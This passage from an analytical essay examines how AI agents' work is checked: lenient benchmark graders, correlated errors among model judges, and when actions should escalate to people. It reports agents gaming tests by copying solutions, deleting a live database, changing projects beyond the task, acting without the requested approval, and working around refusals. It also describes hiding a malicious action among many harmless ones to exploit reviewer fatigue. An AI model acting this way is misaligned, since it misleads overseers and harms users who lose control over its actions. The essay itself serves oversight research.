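| DeepSWE (coding) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas (answers graded by a model judge) | 500 | 72 verdicts change when the judge grades the same answer twice |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 33 | 6 accept output that breaks a requirement |

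In the 24 customer-service tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that crashes at the start also leaves it in the right state. On 23 of them, the grader checks only the database's final state and gives that agent full marks. Winston and colleagues used airline tasks from this benchmark in their solver experiment, so some of the successes they measured may show only that the agent didn't change the database.

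One data-processing grader in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer".

Zhang and colleagues found more faults that made graders too lenient than too strict, whereas OpenAI's first audit found mostly faults of strictness. The difference is at least partly due to how the auditors chose their cases. OpenAI started from problems that a model had failed, which are likely to include overly strict tests, while Zhang and colleagues mostly gave the graders damaged solutions, which a lenient grader may pass. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* also started from failures and found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts it audited were wrong, some because the task itself was broken. Formal methods don't remove the problem, since a benchmark for verified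 software can contain a specification that no program satisfies, as *Vero* (2026) points out.

Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions.

### How much a pass is worth

The chance that passing work is right depends on the quality of the work as well as on the checker's error rates. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the miss rate (wrong work that passes) and b the false-alarm rate (right work that fails). Then

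chance that passing work is right = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator is the right work that passes, and the denominator is everything that passes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, with p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.04:

- Of the 500 right attempts, 480 pass.
- Of the 500 wrong attempts, 150 pass.
- So 630 attempts pass, and 480 of them, or 76%, are right.

These values are realistic for coding. Results from Yao, Wang and colleagues imply that a is about 0.27 across their benchmarks. For b, METR's maintainers looked at changes that failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem, or about 4%. That figure is the share of failures that were right, not b itself, but in this example it would make b about 0.03, which still gives 76%. OpenAI's audits suggest that b is much higher on some benchmarks.

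The table keeps b at 0.04 and varies the other two.

| Share of attempts that are right | 30% of wrong work passes | 10% passes | 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 71% | 83% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% | 95% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

Tests that are good enough for easy work can therefore be nearly useless for hard work. A company that trusts its tests because they worked well on routine fixes could be badly misled when it gives the agent a harder job.

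### Retrying until something passes

Many agents try again when their work fails a test. Retrying produces more passing work, but it doesn't make a pass more trustworthy if the attempts are independent and equally likely to be right.

In the example, each attempt has a 48% chance of being right and passing, a 15% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 37% chance of failing. The agent reaches a second attempt only if the first one failed, a third only if the first two failed, and so on. The chance that it eventually stops with right work is

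0.48 + 0.37 × 0.48 + 0.37² × 0.48 + … = 0.48 / (1 − 0.37) = 76%

The chance that it stops with wrong work is 0.15 / (1 − 0.37), or 24%. Retrying multiplies the chances of passing with correct work and passing with wrong work by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Retries do let more wrong work through. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the agent delivers 48 right results and 15 wrong ones, and reports failure on the other 37. With up to five attempts, it delivers about 76 right results and 24 wrong ones, and hardly ever reports a failure. The company gets more done, but some tasks that would have been reported as failures now come back as wrong results that look finished.

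Retrying makes a pass less trustworthy if tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. With one attempt per task, 76% of passing work is right, because most of the hard tasks fail the check. If the agent keeps trying until every task passes, only 26% of the passes on hard tasks are right, and the share of all passing work that is right falls to 61%. Recording how many attempts each pass took would help, since work that passed on the fifth try deserves more suspicion than work that passed on the first.

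In practice, an agent's attempts are not independent, because it sees what failed. If that helps it understand the task, p, the chance that an attempt is correct, rises. With p at 0.7, 88% of passing work would be correct. But the agent may instead learn only what the test looks for. If that doubled a, the chance that wrong work passes, to 0.6 and left p unchanged, 62% of passing work would be correct.

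### Can better tests close the gap?

Supporters of automated checks reply that these are faults of particular tests, which people can fix. They can add cases, keep some scenarios hidden from the agent, and let the agent revise its work as a human contributor would. For the saved pages, a hidden scenario could start a flash sale, end it after twenty minutes and check the price a visitor then sees. Once an engineer has added that scenario, it should catch any later version of the mistake.

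Adding tests in advance has had limited success. Yao, Wang and colleagues tried SWE-ABS, a system that strengthens a benchmark's tests without using any agent's work. On three benchmarks, it caught 9.9% of the changes that their full audit had found wrong. Auditing a few changes per task and running the resulting tests on the rest worked much better. This caught 72.4% at about 15% of the full audit's cost, although the full audit confirmed only half of its rejections. It seems that people who write tests need to see how agents fail.

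The full audit cost roughly $9 per passing change, much less than an hour of a maintainer's time. But it needs a reference solution, which new tasks don't have. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to write checkers without one. On Terminal-Bench, its checkers rejected 89% of the damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the correct ones. If half of all attempts were correct, about 80% of those that passed would be correct.

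Another option is to turn the maintainer's judgement into criteria that software can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 coding tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Each maintainer listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and any one of these gives a score of zero. Some criteria are ordinary tests, while others limit which files the agent may change or require the agent's own tests to fail on the unfixed code. A model judge scores readability and style.

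The maintainers looked for criteria that were too loose by trying to pass with deliberately wrong solutions, and for criteria that were too strict by writing valid solutions that differed from their own. Cognition reports that wrong solutions pass 81% less often on this benchmark than on SWE-Bench Pro. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

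This is a strong reply, because it shows that much of what maintainers object to can be written down. But the 150 tasks took more than 40 hours of expert work each, or over 6,000 hours in total. That much work can be worthwhile for a benchmark, or for a job that an agent repeats thousands of times, such as issuing refunds, but not for a change that a project makes once.

The criteria also reflect the maintainers' own preferences. In one task, the agent had to send every warning message through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer counted the direct printing as grounds for refusal because a later change to the function could separate the lines. The objection is reasonable, but another maintainer of the project might have accepted the code.

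### Repeating the comparison with current models

The reply about revision is the easiest to test, with only a few changes to METR's design. Researchers would use late-2026 models on recent problems whose fixes the models can't have seen in training, with the projects' own tests running. After a first verdict, each agent would receive the maintainer's comments and have two chances to revise. Human contributors would work under the same conditions. The researchers would also run extended tests on every version to see how many of the maintainers' refusals those tests could have predicted.

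Two maintainers of the same project should review each change separately, without knowing who wrote it. Their agreement would measure how much experts' judgments vary much more directly than the 68% acceptance rate does. Including human changes that the project had previously rejected would show how often maintainers accept bad work, which METR's adjustment assumes never happens. The study would need about 560 changes of each kind to reliably distinguish a 60% acceptance rate from a 68% one, and METR had only 47 human changes.

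The most informative changes would be those that pass every test but that only one of two maintainers accepts. A project could merge them and compare their bugs and repairs over the following year with those of changes that both maintainers accepted. More bugs and repairs in the disputed changes would mean that the stricter maintainer had noticed a real fault that the tests missed, while equal numbers would suggest that the maintainers differed in taste.

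## Do several checkers make the same mistakes?

Tests, model judges and human reviewers all let some bad work through. Using several checkers at once helps only if they make different mistakes, because a second checker that misses exactly what the first one missed adds expense without catching any more bad work.

Five checkers who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 84% of the time. Suppose instead that on half of the questions all five share one judgement, perhaps because they ask the same chatbot, and that this judgement is also right 70% of the time. The chance that the majority is right falls to

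0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77%

Adding more checkers can't raise this above 85%, because half of the questions still depend on the one shared judgement.

Shared judgement reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts even more. Five checkers who all agree are wrong about 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 26% of the time with the shared judgement.

### How much language models' errors overlap

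*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

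A judge that can only approve or block has only one possible wrong answer in each case, so two judges make the same mistake whenever they are both wrong about a case. Very accurate models agree on most cases because they are usually right, and a fair measure of how similar their errors are has to allow for that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called CAPA, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does. Chance agreement here is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Observed agreement is calculated from the probability each model gives to every possible answer, not just its top choice. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy had more similar errors, even though the comparison included only pairs of models from different developers.

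Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the example of five checkers, ρ is 0.5, so the five are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7 independent votes.

Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors,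 did slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

The right answer in this test was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the nine judges were also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

Newer models overlap at least as much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 RewardBench pairs:

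| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average judge is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open-weight models | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

(The ten-judge panel often tied, and a tie counts as wrong.)

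The three models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did, but their majority vote was still the most accurate because each of them is rarely wrong. The number of effective votes is therefore a poor way to choose a panel. It is more useful as a warning that three leading models approving an action provide not much more evidence than one.

### When the agent and its judge come from one developer

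Auto mode has a Claude judge check a Claude agent. Several studies suggest that such a judge will be too lenient. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models check one another's answers to puzzles, mathematics problems and knowledge questions. They measured the benefit of a check as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. (In the earlier coding example, where half of all attempts and 76% of passing ones were right, the benefit would be 26 percentage points.)

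Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, a little more when it checked a model from the same family, and most when it checked a model from a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

Models still favor their own answers when they aren't told who wrote them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The bias also extends to models from the same family. When Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' written answers, it marked 71% of those by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%).

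None of these studies tested agents' actions, so applying their findings to auto mode is an extrapolation. An agent and its judge seem most likely to make the same mistake about what the user consented to. If an agent reads "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, a judge with similar training may well read it the same way. Anthropic's 17% miss rate should already include such shared mistakes, because the 52 cases came from its own coding agent. But a miss rate measured on a different company's agent might be too low.

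A judge from another developer is not automatically better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on very difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 was a relatively weak checker and could not identify the errors of stronger models from other companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among models from one company (0.40). Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but a team should test whether it helps before relying on it.

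### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

People's errors seem to vary more than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on the sentence task, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. A crowd loses this advantage if its members pass the questions to a chatbot.

In the best-known estimate, from 2023, 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise text, a task for which using one is tempting. Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short privacy survey in mid-2025 and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group, but couldn't confirm that the flagged answers came from a model. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution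 in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though people also do this for other reasons.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, have much better data. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with 712,930 submissions they had made. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, it had contributed to only 1.0% of submissions, with no increase over three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have.

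The effect of chatbot use on a crowd check depends on whether the workers who use chatbots can outvote the others. Suppose five workers vote, each has the same chance of using a chatbot, and all the chatbots give the same answer.

| Chance that a worker uses a chatbot | Votes in which chatbot users are the majority |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 120 |
| 80% | 94% |

If workers use chatbots at the rate Sehgal and colleagues measured, people still do most of the checking, but at the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, a crowd check is mostly a model check that costs more. If the shop's agent runs on the same model as the workers' chatbot, the workers may also approve the mistakes they were hired to find.

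When researchers use crowd answers to test a model judge, the judge will appear more accurate than it is if some of those answers came from a model similar to it.

Checking sources may attract more AI use than the average task on Prolific, since assistance was more common on longer and better-paid work. Payment decisions do little to discourage it, because requesters approved 99.6% of assisted submissions. Among assisted submissions to tasks that banned AI, they approved all 60 that had a payment decision. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't examine. Because so few workers are responsible, tracking each worker across many tasks looks more promising than trying to detect AI use in individual answers.

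### A million steps without an error

Voting can work well even among copies of one model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER handled each move separately:

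1. A fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It proposed the next move and the positions that would result.
2. The software discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning.
3. It kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other.
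4. The winning positions went into the next call.

If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 99.9% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. MAKER made no errors over the whole puzzle, whereas a model with that accuracy would make about a thousand without voting.

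The puzzle suited voting because the model's errors were mostly random slips. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. The prompt contained the strategy, each move had one right answer, and software could tell whether two answers matched. A few moves were still unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that other tasks may need stronger ways to keep errors from coinciding.

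If the shop's agent occasionally copies an order number wrongly, three attempts will rarely produce the same wrong number. But if it misunderstands a customer's request for a replacement kettle, it will probably make the same mistake on every attempt.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found that repeated votes by a model judge often shared the same mistake at a simulated refund desk. The judge voted three times on each of 50 runs in which the agent's reply to the customer contained an invented promise. It missed 42 of the 50, and in 32 of those all three votes passed the reply. Voting tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain.

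### Different models, information or kinds of check

Using different models is the easiest remedy, but its results are mixed. On RewardBench, adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best models did better on their own. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for online shopping, 21 judge setups gave only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every member. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

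Giving checkers different information can make a much larger difference. Mohammadi took correct runs from the refund desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply could not detect these faults, however good the model. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It caught 69% of the 200 when it was given every step but told to judge only the reply.

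Combining different kinds of check also helped. Of the 300 faults, Mohammadi's fixed rules caught 200 and the step-by-step judge caught 257. Together they caught 259, which is 59 more than the rules alone but only two more than the judge alone. The rules do, however, cost almost nothing to run. Both checks missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, because the rules don't cover the reply and the judge rarely compared it with the record. A third check that only compares the reply with the record would probably add more than another check of the steps.

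The judge did worse on real faults than on these artificial ones. When a model ran the refund desk itself, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs in which the rules or the final outcome showed a fault.

Different kinds of checker can also make the same mistakes. The testers in Anthropic's approval study blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have blocked about 16 if they had been equally likely to catch any dangerous command. Perhaps the commands that the model missed also looked harmless to people.

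For the shop, the best second check is probably one that uses evidence the first lacks, such as the order record or the payment system's confirmation. Another model is more useful when a message is hard to interpret and no further evidence exists.

### Measuring what a second checker adds

The number that matters is the second checker's miss rate on the bad actions that the first checker let through:

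share missed by both = first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate on what the first missed

Suppose the first judge misses 17% of bad actions and the second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 3.4% of bad actions get past both. But if the second judge misses 70% of the bad actions that got past the first, 11.9% get past both. Testing the judges on different actions can't distinguish these cases, so both have to check the same ones.

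A good experiment would collect an agent's real mistakes and pair each one with a corrected version of the same run. Without the corrected versions, researchers can't tell whether a checker is detecting faults or just flagging many runs. In Mohammadi's results, the judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults it had no way of detecting, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Researchers could also use the corrected versions to count how many good actions each extra checker blocks.

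Every case would go to the first judge and then, whatever its verdict, to several possible second checkers: a model from the same developer, a model from another developer, the first model with access to the order record, a set of fixed rules, and a person. Researchers would need around 100 bad actions that the first judge missed to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often each second checker misses them too. If the first judge misses 17% of bad actions, researchers would need to collect about 600 bad actions.

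If the other developer's model also missed most of the cases that the first judge missed, but the judge with the order record caught them, a company would do better to pay for access to records than for another model. If the other developer's model caught most of those cases without blocking many good actions, a second model would be worth its cost, despite the overlap that Kohli and others have measured.

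## Which decisions should go to a person?

A popular compromise between the rival views is to have software check every action and send a person only those that are irreversible, costly, ambiguous or outside the agent's authority. If the shop's agent refunds $40 on a $40 kettle, software can check the refund against the order, and no person needs to review it. But if an employee tells the agent to "make this right for her", only that employee knows whether the instruction covers a second kettle.

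*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states a version of this as a rule:

escalate ⇔ p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest chance the company accepts, and B is the most the agent may spend on its own. The rule is easy to program but needs exceptions. For example, nobody can unsend an email, so the rule would require an employee to approve every delivery update unless the company exempted routine messages.

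*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the software then suspend the agent, send the decision to a person or another authority, and let the agent continue only after a reply. The suspension is essential. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the last of three rejected calls ran anyway.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the best argument for keeping people involved. They argue that some requests are ambiguous because the user left out necessary information, so even a more capable model couldn't resolve them. They also point out that of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions, and none relied on a model alone to decide what the user wanted. This second argument is weaker now, since Anthropic made auto mode the default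 in August. The argument from ambiguity still holds, but it supports asking people what they want, not asking them to spot danger.

### Designing the prompt

Wang and colleagues break an approval prompt down into several design choices.

| Choice | Options in use or proposed |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command, a batch of actions, a plan, a code change, or wider access |
| How far an approval reaches | This action, this session, or every similar action from now on |
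| What triggers the prompt | Every action, a listed pattern, a high risk score, low confidence, or an attempt to leave a sandbox |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, or a preview of the changes |
| Possible answers | Allow or deny, always allow, edit the action, or reply with comments |

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Letting Claude Code act freely inside one cut its permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. But the sandbox needs the right limits. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a development task because its sandbox allowed changes to live systems.

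"Always allow" also reduces the number of prompts, but each use permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. Only two of the 21 systems had a way to narrow those permissions. A research system called RTBAS asks for approval only before risky actions. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 systems had adopted it.

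When the agent itself decides whether to ask a person, the wording of its instructions matters. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two small models told that "Some actions need approval." The researchers then replaced this sentence with one that limited approval to actions where the rules or the user required it. Unnecessary requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs, while necessary requests barely changed (1,030 before and 1,015 after).

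An agent that lacks a fact can search for it or ask a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who supervises many agents, where a needless question from one agent may delay another that needs help. For an agent with no other work, the best policy depends on how many searches have failed, and two thresholds determine whether to search again or ask. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

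#### Where to put checks in a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placing of checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people use agents and found a common pattern. When the final result was wrong, people went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. If a person has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j, the expected time to finish is

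time to check + P(no error) × time remaining after j + Σ P(first error at m) × (time to find it + time to redo steps m to j + time remaining after m − 1)

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest total.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If a person checks only at the end, there is a 46% chance that they have to search up to 20 steps for an error. If they also check halfway, each half has a 26% chance of containing an error, and each search covers at most ten steps.

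In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks placed this way cut average time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The method suits drafts and edits better than refunds, since it minimises time and assumes the agent can redo a bad step. It also assumes people recognise errors, which the first eight participants failed to do in five of 40 trials.

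### What software practitioners allow and refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) describes in detail how people who use agents at work make these decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey based on their answers. The survey had 115 respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions.

| Response | Requests or conditions |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access (98.1%), an isolated environment (82.2%), clearly limited access (81.3%) |
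| Less likely to allow | Deleting files (69.2%), actions that don't fit the task (67.3%) |
| Would never allow | Sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), full control of the computer (56.1%) |

Most participants were wary of deletions, but only 23.4% would never allow one. Interviewees wanted to know why the agent was trying to delete something and whether a backup existed. The researchers recommend that a prompt state whether the action can be undone, and how. That would be more useful than giving every deletion the same warning.

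Permission to use a resource also differs from permission to do anything with it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its access allowed.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. If an employee at the shop refuses an $80 refund, it's unclear whether the amount is wrong or the customer should get nothing. Separate buttons for "not this way" and "don't do this at all" would make the meaning clear.

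The study relies on self-reports from volunteers the researchers recruited through contacts and social media. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's testers approving 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired or in a hurry.

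### Showing what a series of actions adds up to

A reviewer needs to see more than the next action when the danger lies in earlier steps. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, a harmless-looking file held private data. Their approval screen shows the user's original restriction, word for word; the exact tool, file and recipient; one statement of what the earlier steps and the pending action would do together; and links to the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

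The software behind the screen works as follows:

1. It records every tool call and its effects, ignoring the agent's own account.
2. When the agent writes a file, it lists every input as an ancestor of that file, along with each input's own ancestors.
3. Before an action with outside consequences, it compares the ancestry of whatever would leave with the user's restriction.
4. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown".

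When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers did no better with the new screen than with a plain log of the same facts, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests with either. The software did much better as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. In 120 malicious runs per model, the gate reduced the number with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

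The software caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps when it had the user's own restriction, but only 30 without it. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for asking users what they want to forbid.

Many real tools don't log everything. When the researchers removed some of the records, blocking every unknown case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. They suggest sending these cases to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and propose testing this with deliberately faulty summaries.

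### How more escalation can make a system less safe

Every request uses some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is reliable up to a capacity of C requests and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Between the 25th and 65th requests, one unnecessary request lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points.

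Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 that should be blocked. Turan deliberately made many of them hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored the rest. Actions that scored above a cut-off went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran. Turan varied the cut-off to find what share of actions it was safest to escalate.

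| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores are real model outputs, but the reviewer's fatigue is simulated. Turan acknowledges that the harm from escalating everything follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan also measured agreement about risk among three simulated reviewers, which were language models playing different characters. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.52), with the cautious one calling 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

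Neither 64% nor 72% is a good target, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's definition, which includes those that merely needed approval. Far fewer actions are dangerous in ordinary work, so the safest share to send to a person is probably much lower. Real reviewers may also start out much worse than Turan assumes. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, slightly below the 20% that Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. For such reviewers, clearer prompts would probably help more than fewer prompts.

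In the model, an attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Suppose a system escalates 88% of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has seen 44 requests, and the malicious one is the 45th. If the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests, the malicious action has a 40% chance of getting through. If the system escalated only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer would not tire until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. This assumes that the system would still escalate the malicious action.

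A little evidence from outside simulations suggests that sending only selected cases to people helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which this improved detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% over having people review everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is a single comparison at one setting.

### Ask a person, or just block?

Turan's system can only allow an action or ask a person about it, so a person has to review even the most obviously destructive command. Most real systems can also block actions. Whether it is better to block an action or ask about it depends on how well people handle the flagged actions.

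If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the judge would flag about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones at auto mode's March error rates. Blocking everything flagged would stop those 8 but also interrupt legitimate work 40 times. Suppose a person reviews the flagged actions instead and does as well as Yan's participants who had to approve or refuse every action. Those participants refused 60% of overreach and allowed 94% of required actions. At those rates, the person would allow about 38 of the harmless actions and about 3 of the dangerous ones.

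Asking is then better than blocking only if one dangerous action does less harm than about 12 needless blocks. That may well be true of a small goodwill refund, but not of deleting a live database. The numbers are rough, and Yan's participants may have wanted some of the overreach they approved. Still, the results are evidence against the common rule that anything irreversible should go to a person. It would be safer to block an irreversible action unless the user has specifically asked for it, and to ask questions only when the user has information the software lacks.

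### What deployed agents do

Companies have made very different choices about when a person decides.

| Agent | When a person decides | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent | Before actions with real-world consequences; the user must also watch it on sensitive sites such as email | It refuses some high-risk tasks altogether |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Before every action that a permission covers | Users can't approve in advance |
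| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | When an action would cross the sandbox's limits | Actions inside the sandbox run |
| Devin, Cognition's coding agent | After it proposes a plan, and again when the code is ready | It works alone in between |
| Claude Code in auto mode | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | Rules and a model judge decide |

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT required approval for every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which succeeded Operator, had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely.

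The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without asking. Its stated reason was that the request had implied permission. Users could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. Codex was clearer because its automatic reviewer had its own setting, which was off by default, though it applied to every tool at once. The researchers couldn't inspect the closed software, and these products change quickly.

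Approving plans seems a better use of people's time than approving commands, because people can compare a plan with what they wanted. The finished work still needs a check. Auto mode's fallback detects when an agent is stuck by counting blocked actions, but the count doesn't measure how serious those actions are. A single blocked attempt to delete a database therefore doesn't reach the user, and neither does a dangerous action that the judge mistakenly allows.

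### When the software is sure but wrong

Risk-based escalation depends on software detecting when its judgments are unreliable. A rule that escalates only low-confidence decisions would not catch auto mode's typical miss, in which the judge wrongly concludes that the user has agreed. Ji and colleagues' test is an equal problem for this approach, because the judge did worst on ambiguous requests, the ones a person is supposed to see.

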